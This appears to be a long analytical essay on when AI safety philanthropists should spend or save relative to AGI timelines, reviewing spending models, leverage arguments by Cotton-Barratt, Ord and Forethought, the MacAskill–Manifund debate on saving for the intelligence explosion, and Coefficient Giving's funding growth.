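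The model also assumes that the funder's spending can't delay AGI and that better AI doesn't speed up safety research. The authors expected both assumptions to have little effect, at least when AGI is near. The first assumption is hard to accept in a model where half the money buys influence over AI development. If some of that influence could slow development, spending on it would be worth more.

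Readers of the post also doubted that funders could find enough good projects. One suggested that funders might already be supporting every project they thought worthwhile, and that much higher spending might do harm by giving donors a reputation for extravagance. The model assumes that more money always buys something useful. The authors recognised that funders were short of good projects and of time to assess them, and said the model could be extended so that expanding slowly brought better returns. This change would probably reduce the first year's budget most, though it could also favour starting to expand earlier.

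Trammell objected more broadly to the model's assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money must consider how other donors will respond, which makes this a game theory problem and can change the best schedule. Cook thought the assumption was a reasonable approximation because AI safety donors share a goal. Even if they do, they disagree about timelines, so they won't agree on one schedule. A small donor shouldn't copy the model's spending percentages, but can still use the model to judge whether the field as a whole is spending too slowly.

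### What has changed since 2022

The $4 billion starting figure came from an estimate of $32.3 billion for the wealth of donors in effective altruism, of which the authors assigned at least an eighth to AI safety. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, less than three weeks after the authors published the model. Without his fortune, the same method gives roughly $2 billion. The growth rate also depended on his fortune, since donors' wealth had grown by about 21 percent a year since 2015 with it included, but by 6 or 7 percent without it.

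Less money and slower growth both lower the best spending rate. But since then, AI companies have created a new group of potential donors. Manifund describes people who have promised to donate their wealth in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI but can't yet sell their shares. The model makes all growth proportional to the money already saved, so spending a dollar today wrongly reduces what future donors bring, and saving looks better than it is. The paper reports experiments with a separate flow of new donors and says that adding one probably wouldn't change its recommendations much, but those experiments were preliminary and came before the growth in AI fortunes.

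The model's arrival dates are also outdated. Metaculus's median was 2040 in October 2022, and its latest is November 2030. The model's 2030 cases assumed AGI was eight years away, so they don't show how fast to spend now that 2030 is only four years away. The aggressive distribution has a median wait of five years, which is shorter than in any of the nine cases. The conservative one has a median wait of 25 years, which falls between the 2040 and 2050 cases, where the best spending rates were 5 to 18 percent.

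Cook hoped to publish a new version assuming less capital and earlier dates, but none seems to have appeared. Newer work on timing mostly concerns AI developers rather than donors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) studies when to do safety research that uses developers' computing power, and accounts for the services that customers lose if the research delays a model.

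*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyzes when a developer should pause to do safety research and, unlike Cook and Corlouer, accounts for the help that stronger AI could give. Pausing early makes more of the later development safer, but pausing late allows the research to use better models. Waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early findings would go out of date. If the same is true for donors, the case for waiting depends partly on how quickly today's safety research loses its value. Cook guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, but the spending model's rate of decay would leave about 43 percent.

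## Whether early or late arrival deserves more weight

Dickens's spending rule weights each possible AGI date only by its probability. But the same grant may do much more good if AGI arrives at one time than at another. Leverage is the amount of good a given resource does if AGI comes at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that time is. A grant's expected value is the sum, over all possible dates, of

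probability of the date × leverage at that date.

Suppose AGI is three times as likely to arrive in 2036 as in 2028, but a grant would do five times as much good if AGI arrives in 2028. The 2028 case then adds more to the grant's expected value, so a funder who looked only at probabilities and designed the grant for 2036 would choose the wrong date.

### Fewer people and no second chance

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for preparing for early AI more than its probability alone would justify. If AI comes soon, only the people already working on safety can do anything about it, but if it comes in 50 years, many others will have worked on the problem. Extra work does less good when it adds to a larger total, so today's work matters most if AI comes early.

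The paper compares human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with arrival 20 to 70 years away ("later"). Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total. Extra work on the "soon" problem, relative to the "later" one, is worth

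(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will do on it before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. These multiply to 3.3, so by these guesses extra work on the "soon" problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the "soon" problem was less than a quarter as likely to arise.

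A second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work later. The third ratio then compares the work done so far (the median guess was 3), and the relevance ratio drops out. The result is 0.66, which makes work on the "later" problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned only weakly towards early dates. Guesses for r_later / r_soon ranged from 1.4 to 30, so using a different person's numbers could reverse the answer.

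Some of these inputs have changed since 2015. In several newer forecasts, arrival by 2035, the end of the "soon" period, is at least as likely as later arrival. With a probability ratio of 1 and the other guesses unchanged, the two models give 15 and 3, so both favour early dates. But if most AI safety work now prepares for early arrival, the ratio of past work may have fallen below 1, in which case the second model would favour late dates again.

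### Which work to do first

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, divided work into kinds that benefit from starting early and kinds that benefit from waiting. Direct research on a distant risk suffers from what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a risk is, the less anyone knows about what will help, so a researcher may study the wrong risk or do work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

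Work that changes a field's direction, improves people's skills or brings in more people and money is better done early, because the benefits last or compound. An hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that must be done in many successive stages also needs an early start, though Ord was less sure how many years such research takes.

Ord therefore recommended about a decade of mainly strategy, training and recruitment, followed by more direct research. This advice assumed a long wait, since a survey at the time gave medians of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI. If the median is five years away, as in the aggressive distribution, nearsightedness is a smaller problem and recruitment has little time to compound, so the same reasoning favours direct research now.

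Growth and research also depend on each other. A reader replied in 2014 that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, and Ord accepted some early research for that purpose. A reader who returned to the essay in January 2026 thought more effort should have gone into growth and less into research over the previous decade, because the field was still short of talent.

### Forethought's three scenarios

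Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three possible arrival dates for AI that can do all AI research, a milestone close to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | a current US company | probably the US, possibly China | the US or China, about equally |
| The world by then | much like today's | has had a decade to adapt to AI | has used AI throughout the economy for years |
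| Progress after that date | fastest | slower | slowest |
| AI safety field | rich, but unable to spend most of its money in time | has had eight more years to grow | knows more, but may have few good opportunities |

A funder can improve the long-term future by making an AI takeover less likely, or by making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Call the chance of avoiding takeover P, and the value of a future without takeover V. V runs from 0, as bad as takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. If a grant raises these to P′ and V′, the gain is

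(P′ − P) × V + P′ × (V′ − V).

The first term is the benefit of reducing takeover risk, which is larger if the future being saved is good. People who argue for early dates usually consider only P′ − P.

Two researchers, whom Forethought identifies as Mia and Will, separately estimated V for each date. They assumed that almost all the future's value lies in outcomes close to the best achievable, and that society must avoid several failures to reach one. The table gives the percentage chance of avoiding each failure, assuming no takeover and success in the rows above. Mia's figure comes first.

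| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling everything | 76 / 80.1 | 80 / 86.5 | 75 / 80.1 |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or pandemic | 97 / 98.5 | 96 / 97 | 95 / 95.5 |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57 / 16 | 65 / 19.5 | 55 / 13.7 |
| People reflect well and different value systems can compromise | 50 / 34.5 | 55 / 41.6 | 40 / 40.1 |
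| Value of the future (V) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The future is therefore worth 29 percent more with AGI in 2035 than in 2027 on Mia's figures, and 54 percent more on Will's. Forethought rounds this to 30 to 50 percent. It also estimates that the future is worth 55 to 90 percent more with AGI in 2035 than in 2045, but the upper end is too high because Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this lowers the advantage on Mia's figures from 93 percent to 75 percent, and 2035 still comes out best.

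### How much more risk an early grant must remove

If the two dates are equally likely, a grant aimed at 2027 has to remove 1.29 to 1.54 times as much takeover risk as one aimed at 2035. A funder who could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. When the dates aren't equally likely, the early grant is better if

risk removed early / risk removed late > (V_late / V_early) × (p_late / p_early).

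The invented distributions include dates close to these, at the end of 2028 and 2036. The aggressive distribution makes the two dates equally likely, so to break even the early grant must still remove 1.3 to 1.5 times as much risk as the late one. The even mix makes 2036 twice as likely as 2028, which raises the break-even to 2.6 to 3.1 times. Someone who follows the AI Futures Project's November forecast might instead consider the early date twice as likely, and the early grant would then need to remove only 65 to 77 percent as much risk as the late one.

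### The judgements behind the estimate

Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future looks worse after AGI in 2027, but its direct effect in the table is small. If the rows on values and reflection were the same for 2027 and 2035, the future after AGI in 2035 would be only 4 percent better on Mia's figures and 6 percent better on Will's. Both researchers think milder concentrations of power affect people's values too, but Mia calls the numbers in those two rows "illegible guesses", and Will is especially unsure about the last row.

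Those rows matter so much because only near-best futures have value in the model. A funder who thinks any free and prosperous future would be nearly as good can ignore those rows, which lowers the break-even to about 1.05.

The case against very late dates depends heavily on assumptions about China. Mia estimates the chance that China gains a lead large enough to dominate every rival at 10 percent in 2027, 30 percent in 2035 and 50 percent in 2045, and gives such a lead a 50 percent chance of ending in extreme concentration of power. For a US lead, the chance of that outcome is 22 percent in 2027 and falls to 7 percent by 2045. If a Chinese lead were no more dangerous than a US one, Mia's estimate of the chance of avoiding extreme concentration would keep rising, from about 79 percent in 2027 to 92 percent in 2035 and 94 percent in 2045.

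Mia and Will initially expected the future to go better if AGI arrived later. They now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. They care more about the method than the numbers, and a funder should too. V belongs in the calculation, but a factor of 1.3 or 1.5 is small compared with the uncertainty about how much a grant can reduce risk, which Forethought doesn't estimate.

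### Why researchers and funders may choose different dates

Forethought gives reasons for putting more weight on either early or late arrival. If AGI arrives later, the field has more time to grow. But governments and other donors also have more time to act, so the world is more likely to deal with takeover risk without the funder's help.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well exceed the break-even for 2027. Funders probably don't, because grantees would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars well that quickly. If AGI arrives later, funders can expand gradually. They may also have a long period in which they can pay for AI systems to do research, and copying a capable AI is much easier than recruiting and training people. Forethought therefore advises funders who want to prevent AI takeover to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035.

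This argument is strongest for very large funders. A funder with $5 million can find good projects within months, and a grant that lets an experienced researcher start work now has an effect as early as the researcher's own decision to start would. The note is also almost a year old, so a new grant has half as long to affect the 2027 case as one made in January.

Forethought suggests that the field's resources could keep growing by 10 to 25 percent a year, making them two to six times as large after eight years. The field could then remove more risk in total, but on Cotton-Barratt's assumption a grant of fixed size would do only a half to a sixth as much good. A donor whose money grew as fast as the field's would lose nothing by waiting.

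The upper end of that growth range may be too high. A footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, says committed money grew by 24 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, excluding FTX. The amounts it gives imply 20 percent a year, still far above Cook and Corlouer's 6 or 7 percent.

### Improving the future instead of preventing takeover

Forethought tentatively recommends planning for later dates, such as 2045, for work meant to improve the future if no takeover happens. This work only matters if humanity avoids takeover, which is probably more likely if society has longer to prepare and AI improves more slowly. However, today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns about human values from human writing, and later systems might not. The field also probably has the most influence now, while many of its members work at or with the leading AI companies.

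The low values in the table strengthen the case for this kind of work. On Will's figures for 2035, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.0007 to the expected value of the future. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80 percent, raising V by one point adds 0.008, about 12 times as much. Raising V by a point may be far harder than lowering takeover risk by a point, and nobody has estimated the cost of either.

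Leaders of existential risk work are similarly divided. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, taken before the February 2026 Summit, respondents rated whether the field should put more or fewer resources into several problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14. Respondents whose median AGI date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for it, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer.

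The group as a whole favoured more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power (+0.78) and on improving the long-term future (+0.51). Only 15 percent put technical safety research among the three areas most in need of significantly more resources, which placed it tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked highest.

The split fits Forethought's analysis, but respondents with later dates also tended to see less existential risk, which is by itself a reason to spend less on preventing takeover. One critic also noted that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined the whole field growing, while others divided a fixed budget and had to cut something.

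### Ord's hedge and the case for short timelines

In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recommends hedging against early AGI but also supporting work that takes years to mature, such as founding research fields and organisations, doing foundational research and training students. Ord helped start Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, the founder of AI governance had to explain the idea to people, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples are successes chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how often slow projects work.

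Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they consider that AGI may come early, because the best option is often several times better than the next. Ord also accepts that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

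By 2035, the world may have different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and much angrier voters. Ord therefore wants some grants that don't depend on today's politics. He also warns against claims that would discredit the field if AGI came late, a danger Cotton-Barratt raised in 2015.

Ord put the worry about betting on early AGI more bluntly when responding to *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026), a call for suggestions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called the community's position "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". In a later interview with Wiblin, he also urged governments to pursue institutions and treaties that may take many years to build.

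A commenter on the forum version of Ord's Forethought essay agrees that forecasts should be broad, but argues that most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter gives a 25 percent chance that AI can do all AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five, compared with Ord's 20 percent for transformative AI. These are different events, but much of the disagreement is clearly about probability.

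The reply also claims that work aimed at early AGI has more leverage, because early arrival is riskier, fewer people are prepared for it, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. Its author expects this work to remain useful if AGI comes late, and work aimed at late AGI to be less useful if AGI comes early. The counterargument the author finds most persuasive, which is close to Forethought's, is that much of the work should go into improving the future, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines.

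Another reader disputes that the field is hedging well. This reader argues that people do too much research on making AI safe and too little to slow AI down, even though slowing it down becomes more valuable if there isn't time to finish the research. If so, the field could expect AGI early and still neglect work that early arrival makes more valuable.

*Timelines to what?* quantifies the case for early dates. It multiplies Greenblatt's estimates of how much each period matters for decisions by guesses about leverage, which gives weights of 44 percent for the years before 2029, 24 percent for 2029 to 2032, 19 percent for 2033 to 2036 and 13 percent for later years. With these weights, a master's degree no longer looks worthwhile, because the student would miss the most important years. But more than half the weight still falls after 2028. The author suspects that the field already divides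 its effort in roughly these proportions, which conflicts with Ord's description of a bet.

### Matching grants to dates

Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that AI safety strategies take different amounts of time to produce results. The next table combines examples from Delaney, Ord and Forethought, with approximate times.

| Time needed | Grants | Most useful if AGI comes |
|---|---|---|
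| Up to two years | Plans that use existing safety techniques, policy work inside AI companies, research by experienced people who can start now | early |
| About five years | Books, PhDs, major career changes | in the 2030s or later |
| Ten years or more | New research fields, support for junior politicians, a strong AI safety community in China | late |
| Varies | US government policy, direct research that also trains new researchers | at almost any date |

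In a hypothetical example, a quick grant and a slow grant cost the same. The quick grant does 3 units of good if AGI comes at the end of 2028 but only 1 unit if it comes later, because some of the work goes out of date. The slow grant needs just over ten years, so it does no good if AGI comes by the end of 2036 and does 4 units of good if it comes after that.

| Expected good | Aggressive | Conservative | Even mix |
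|---|---|---|---|
| Quick grant | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Slow grant | 1 | 3 | 2 |

With these invented numbers, the slow grant is better unless the aggressive distribution gets more than 80 percent of the weight. On the even mix, the quick grant would match the slow one if it did 9 units of good in the 2028 case instead of 3, and would beat it if it did 2 units instead of 1 at later dates. Whether quick work stays useful can therefore matter as much as how much good it does in the earliest case. A funder can make quick work more likely to stay useful by choosing projects that also train people or build lasting organisations.

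Slow grants may also be useful after the first AGI arrives. A reader replying to Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that superintelligence could still be a long way off when an early form of AGI arrives. If so, a ten-year research programme could still help make superintelligence safe.

Few funders should choose only one kind of grant, since the best projects of each kind run out. A small funder should also look at what everyone else supports and fill the gaps. This is currently difficult because, as Ord admits, the field's full portfolio is hard to know. Large funders could help by publishing when they expect each grant to produce results.

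## Whether to spend before AGI or save for its arrival

The fast spending rates in Dickens's 2026 rule and Cook and Corlouer's model depend largely on the assumption that money has no value once AGI arrives. In July 2026, Forethought researchers William MacAskill and Tom Davidson challenged this assumption, arguing that large donors should give most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems doing AI research make AI progress much faster.

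### The case for waiting

In Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which discusses unfinished research, MacAskill and Davidson argue that anyone who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because markets don't seem to have priced it in.

MacAskill and Davidson also expect money to become easier to use. Today, a donor who wants to spend $1 billion on research needs organisations that can hire and manage many people, and these take years to build. Once AI can fully replace human workers, the donor can buy the work directly. AI researchers could work on whatever the donor thinks most neglected, such as pandemic defences, the inner workings of AI models, or subjects that need no laboratory, like population ethics. They also foresee a period of "crazy philanthropic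 bargains" when expert thinking becomes cheap, open to donors who adapt faster than large institutions.

According to Manifund, which saw a draft of the research, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away only 5 percent of its money before the end of 2029. A funder who followed Dickens's rule from 2027 would spend 13 percent by then under the conservative distribution and 51 percent under the aggressive one. MacAskill's low figure therefore comes mainly from the belief that money will still be useful during the intelligence explosion.

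In an October follow-up, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor also discussed how donors might spend money after superintelligence arrives. They argued that wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving to others.

### MacAskill and Davidson's own doubts

MacAskill worries that the whole argument fails if donors can only learn to give well at scale through trial and error. If a programme needs three rounds of trials that each take a year, a donor who starts it during the intelligence explosion will wait three years for a good version, however much AI labour is for sale.

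Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether new donors will crowd out old ones, whether a richer world will offer worse opportunities, and whether overspending attracts grifters. Saving also carries the risk that donors' values will change. Donors could protect against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution, though a constitution written now might be a poor fit for the world of the intelligence explosion.

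They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill's own estimate helps explain why. Manifund quotes him as saying that good opportunities today could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $300 million a year, they would absorb about $1 billion between August 2026 and the end of 2029, which is 5 percent of a $20 billion fortune but all of a $1 billion one. A donor with $1 million won't run out of good projects, so the difficulty of hiring is no reason for that donor to wait.

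### Why Manifund would spend faster

Manifund, which runs grantmaking programmes, thinks a large donor should give away 30 to 50 percent of their money by the end of 2029. For a donor with $10 billion, that means giving $3 billion to $5 billion instead of $500 million. Either plan would leave at least half the money for later.

New organisations need time to work out what to do, find people who want what they offer, and earn the trust of staff and outsiders. A donor who wants strong organisations to expand during the intelligence explosion therefore has to start them before it begins. Early grants also give the donor practice and show which approaches work.

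MacAskill accepts part of this. He distinguishes ordinary giving, investing to give later, and spending now on things that will help a donor give more and better at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best. Manifund answers that ordinary giving already does much the same, because most grants build organisations and teach donors something. If so, 5 percent is hard to defend even by MacAskill's reasoning.

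Some preparations are slow for physical reasons. A reader of Manifund's reply mentions growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. The reader wants this work done well before AGI because they expect the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI approaches.

Manifund also worries that people may have lost their influence by the time savers start to spend. MacAskill suggests that a donor could let "some aligned AI" run a foundation. Manifund replies that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. This objection is strongest for technical safety research, because the donor would have to trust the AI before paying it to find out how to make AI trustworthy. Manifund would rather pay for AI's help now, while people can still direct it.

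Another comment on the reply quotes Mowshowitz, who calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time savers spend, either humanity will already have lost, or it will be winning and funding will be abundant. He adds that investing in AI may speed up its development. But buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no cash, so one donor's effect is probably small.

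Mowshowitz's two outcomes leave out the period MacAskill is counting on, when AI labour is already for sale and people can still affect the result. To spend $10 billion in that period, a donor would have to spend about $110 million a day if it lasted three months, but only about $9 million a day if it lasted three years, with some time to learn from mistakes.

Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply, thinks the disagreement also reflects what donors are trying to achieve. MacAskill believes the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so aiming for the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. Saving makes more sense for a donor who shares that view, because how to influence the long-term future may be clearer once the intelligence explosion has begun.

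Manifund also disputes that good uses for money are scarce now. It points to the $20 billion it expected people to spend on the 2026 US elections, but this is a poor example for many funders, because US law bars charitable foundations from paying for election campaigns. Manifund suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, so it would gain from faster giving.

### A billion dollars that grows tenfold

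Manifund expects philanthropic funding to grow faster than investments in AI, because most future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and supply half of all funding, or wait until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion. But other people's AI wealth also grows tenfold in that time, so the giving it could support rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The donor's share is then 1 percent. If a donor's impact is proportional to that share, waiting makes the impact 50 times smaller.

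The investment return doesn't affect the donor's share in this example, since it multiplies everyone's money equally. If nobody's wealth had grown, the donor would still supply only $1 billion out of $101 billion. The share falls only because new donors arrive, so the size of the drop depends on how much they give to the same causes.

Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* suggests that donors connected with OpenAI and Anthropic might have $400 billion and spend about 10 percent of it, or $40 billion, each year. In the last row below, a tenth of that $40 billion is assumed to go to AI safety.

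| Others' yearly giving, before it grows tenfold | Share from giving $1 billion now | Share from giving $10 billion later |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50 percent | 1 percent |
| $40 billion | 50 percent | 2.4 percent |
| $4 billion | 50 percent | 20 percent |

Giving now beats saving in every row, but by a factor of only 2.5 in the last row. That advantage could disappear if the new donors sell their AI shares early. If they are still giving $4 billion a year when the saver's money has grown tenfold, the saver supplies 71 percent of the total.

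The new money is likely to start arriving soon. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. MacAskill expects new charitable money "in a staggered way over the next year", according to an interview quoted by nescio13 (2026) in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*. Existing AI safety donors may therefore supply so much of the field's money for only a few more months.

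Spending may achieve far more in one year than in another, so a donor's share of funding isn't all that matters. In Manifund's example, the donor's share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, so waiting does as much good as giving now if everyone's giving in the later year does 50 times as much good in total as everyone's giving now. The later year has about 500 times as much money, so the average dollar then needs to do only a tenth as much good as a dollar does now.

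In Cook and Corlouer's model, increasing the yearly research budget 500-fold produces only about 6.5 times as much new research. MacAskill's argument for waiting depends on AI labour removing most of these diminishing returns. If it does, a donor can lose nearly all of a large share and still do more good by waiting.

### What AI investments might return

A reader of Dickens's 2026 post thought its assumed return of 5 percent a year was far too low and suggested 50 to 100 percent, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. However, these funds are hard to get into without being very wealthy.

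| Yearly return | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 50 percent | 3.4 times | 7.6 times | 58 times |
| 100 percent | 8 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |

Even at 50 percent a year, money takes almost six years to grow tenfold, longer than the aggressive distribution's median wait of five years for AGI. A donor who expects AGI that soon can count on a tenfold return only if AI shares rise faster than 50 percent a year as AGI approaches.

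The reader also gave a reason that doesn't rely on past returns. AI, robotics, semiconductors and their suppliers make up about 3 percent of the world's capital, and after an intelligence explosion they might make up nearly all of it. The current owners' holdings would then grow about thirtyfold over roughly a decade, or 40 percent a year. But much of the industries' growth would come from new investment in data centres and factories. If later investors end up owning half of the enlarged industries, the early owners' holdings would grow about 16-fold.

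The answer in the discussion was that donors should either extrapolate from history, using the long-run market return of about 5 percent, or explain why other investors haven't noticed that AI investments will do better. Shares that did unusually well for three to five years have tended to lag behind the market afterwards, and successful mutual funds have tended to fall back to average. By default, several years of very high returns are therefore weak evidence that future returns will be lower than the market's.

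For that reason, the funds' record doesn't justify expecting 50 percent a year, but a donor with a specific view of AGI that most investors don't share might still have reason to expect it. A reader of Manifund's reply doubted that such an advantage over other investors is easy to find, arguing that if it were, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

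AI shares could also crash. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), shared for the Effective Altruism Forum's Funding Strategy Week in November, includes questions about the field's dependence on AI companies, such as how likely the leading ones are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported getting an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher.

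Chen suspects that the main AI safety funders are all heavily exposed to AI, so a crash would hit most of a grantee's funders at the same time. Another respondent thought this might not matter much, because safety funding is less useful if AI has stalled. By the same reasoning, AI shares suit a saver who wants money mainly if AGI comes soon, because the shares should be worth most then.

Manifund's model of impact gives a reason to hold assets other than AI shares. For example, a saver might have $1 billion while other donors give $100 billion a year out of AI wealth, and AI shares might either rise tenfold or fall by 80 percent. A saver who holds AI shares supplies 1 percent of funding either way. A saver who holds cash supplies 0.1 percent after the rise and 4.8 percent after the crash. On these numbers, cash gives the higher expected share of funding if the chance of a crash is above 19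 percent.

### What interest rates imply about AGI

Interest rates offer one check on whether markets have overlooked AGI. The connection is the subject of *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, a working paper cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If either belief were widespread, people would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). A standard approximation is

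real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × yearly growth in consumption.

Here θ sets how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. At θ = 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar.

With θ at 1, impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. If everyone expected AGI to arrive in ten years and raise growth to 20 percent, they would expect a real rate of 21 percent after that. A 30-year bond would cover ten years at 3 percent and twenty at 21, so it should already pay about 15 percent a year above inflation. Long-term government bonds pay far less, so bond investors as a group can't be expecting this kind of AGI.

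People who trust markets can treat low interest rates as evidence against early AGI, while those confident in early AGI can conclude that investors are wrong and assets are mispriced, which is close to MacAskill and Davidson's position. Rates could also stay low if savers expect AGI but think it will enrich only a few people, because they wouldn't expect their own consumption to grow.

Companies' spending gives a different impression. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites investment of more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure by four large technology firms, far more than in any earlier AI boom. The review warns that firms may be spending because they fear a rival will beat them. Still, AI share prices may reflect much higher hopes than bond prices do. In that case, a donor who expects AGI soon should try to borrow at low long-term rates instead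 of counting on AI shares to rise tenfold, and could either give the borrowed money away now or invest it.

The formula also implies that a high return can be worth less to a donor than it appears. At 20 percent growth and θ = 1, an extra dollar does about 17 percent less good after a year because everyone is richer, which cancels nearly all of a 21 percent return. Only the part of the return that comes from other investors' mistakes leaves a donor much better off. The offset would be smaller for safety research, whose value needn't fall as consumers get richer, unless other donors also use their new wealth to fund it.

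### When an early date favours saving

Saving a dollar does more good than giving it now if

growth × chance the money is still useful × good per dollar then, compared with now > 1.

The chance in the middle is the chance that the money is still useful. It accounts for risks such as the donor losing the money, AI taking over first, or the intelligence explosion ending before the donor can spend. The table's numbers are invented, including the 50 percent it uses for this chance.

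| | Growth | Good per dollar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares soar and giving stays as effective | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| AI shares soar but new donors crowd the field | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Five years of ordinary returns | 1.28 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary returns, but AI labour makes giving more effective | 1.28 | 3 | 1.9 |

A donor who is sure that AGI will arrive in five years could be in any of these rows. The first and last favour saving, and the other two favour giving now. The last row favours saving even without extraordinary returns, so someone who rejects the tenfold figure can still accept MacAskill's conclusion if AI labour is likely to make each dollar achieve three times as much. If the money is certain to be useless after AGI, every row gives zero, and the donor should spend everything before then, as in Dickens's rule.

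Each extra dollar a donor gives now also does less good, because the best projects get funded first. A large donor should therefore keep giving until the next grant would do only as much good as saving the money. They might reach that point after giving away a small part of their fortune, while a small donor may never reach it.

MacAskill's 5 percent also depends on when the intelligence explosion begins. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can do all AI research to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the intelligence explosion could be well under way before the end of 2029. Donors following MacAskill's reasoning would then spend most of their money by that date, which could be more than Manifund recommends. A donor who wants to save for the intelligence explosion should therefore tie the plan to what AI can do rather than to a year. One possible trigger is AI completing a funded research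 project without human help, which the donor could test for now by paying AI systems to attempt small projects.

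## What funders did between 2024 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, expects to commit about six times as much to the field in 2026 as in 2024. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals. The AI column covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

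| | AI commitments | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient presumably counts a multi-year grant in full when it approves it. Epoch AI's latest $68 million covers three years and Redwood Research's $70 million covers two, so grantees' yearly budgets will rise less steeply than Coefficient's totals.

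The executive who leads this work gives two main reasons for the increase. First, the executive and many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. The executive cites coding agents and the revenue growth of AI companies. Second, Coefficient expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. It thinks money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Manifund makes much the same argument against saving for the intelligence explosion.

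At Coefficient, Claire Zabel leads a team formed in 2025 that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover one subject and hedge across possible arrival dates, and the executive thinks most of their work would be worthwhile even if transformative AI took much longer. This resembles the mix Ord recommends, although Coefficient gives no figures for how it divides money between early and late arrival.

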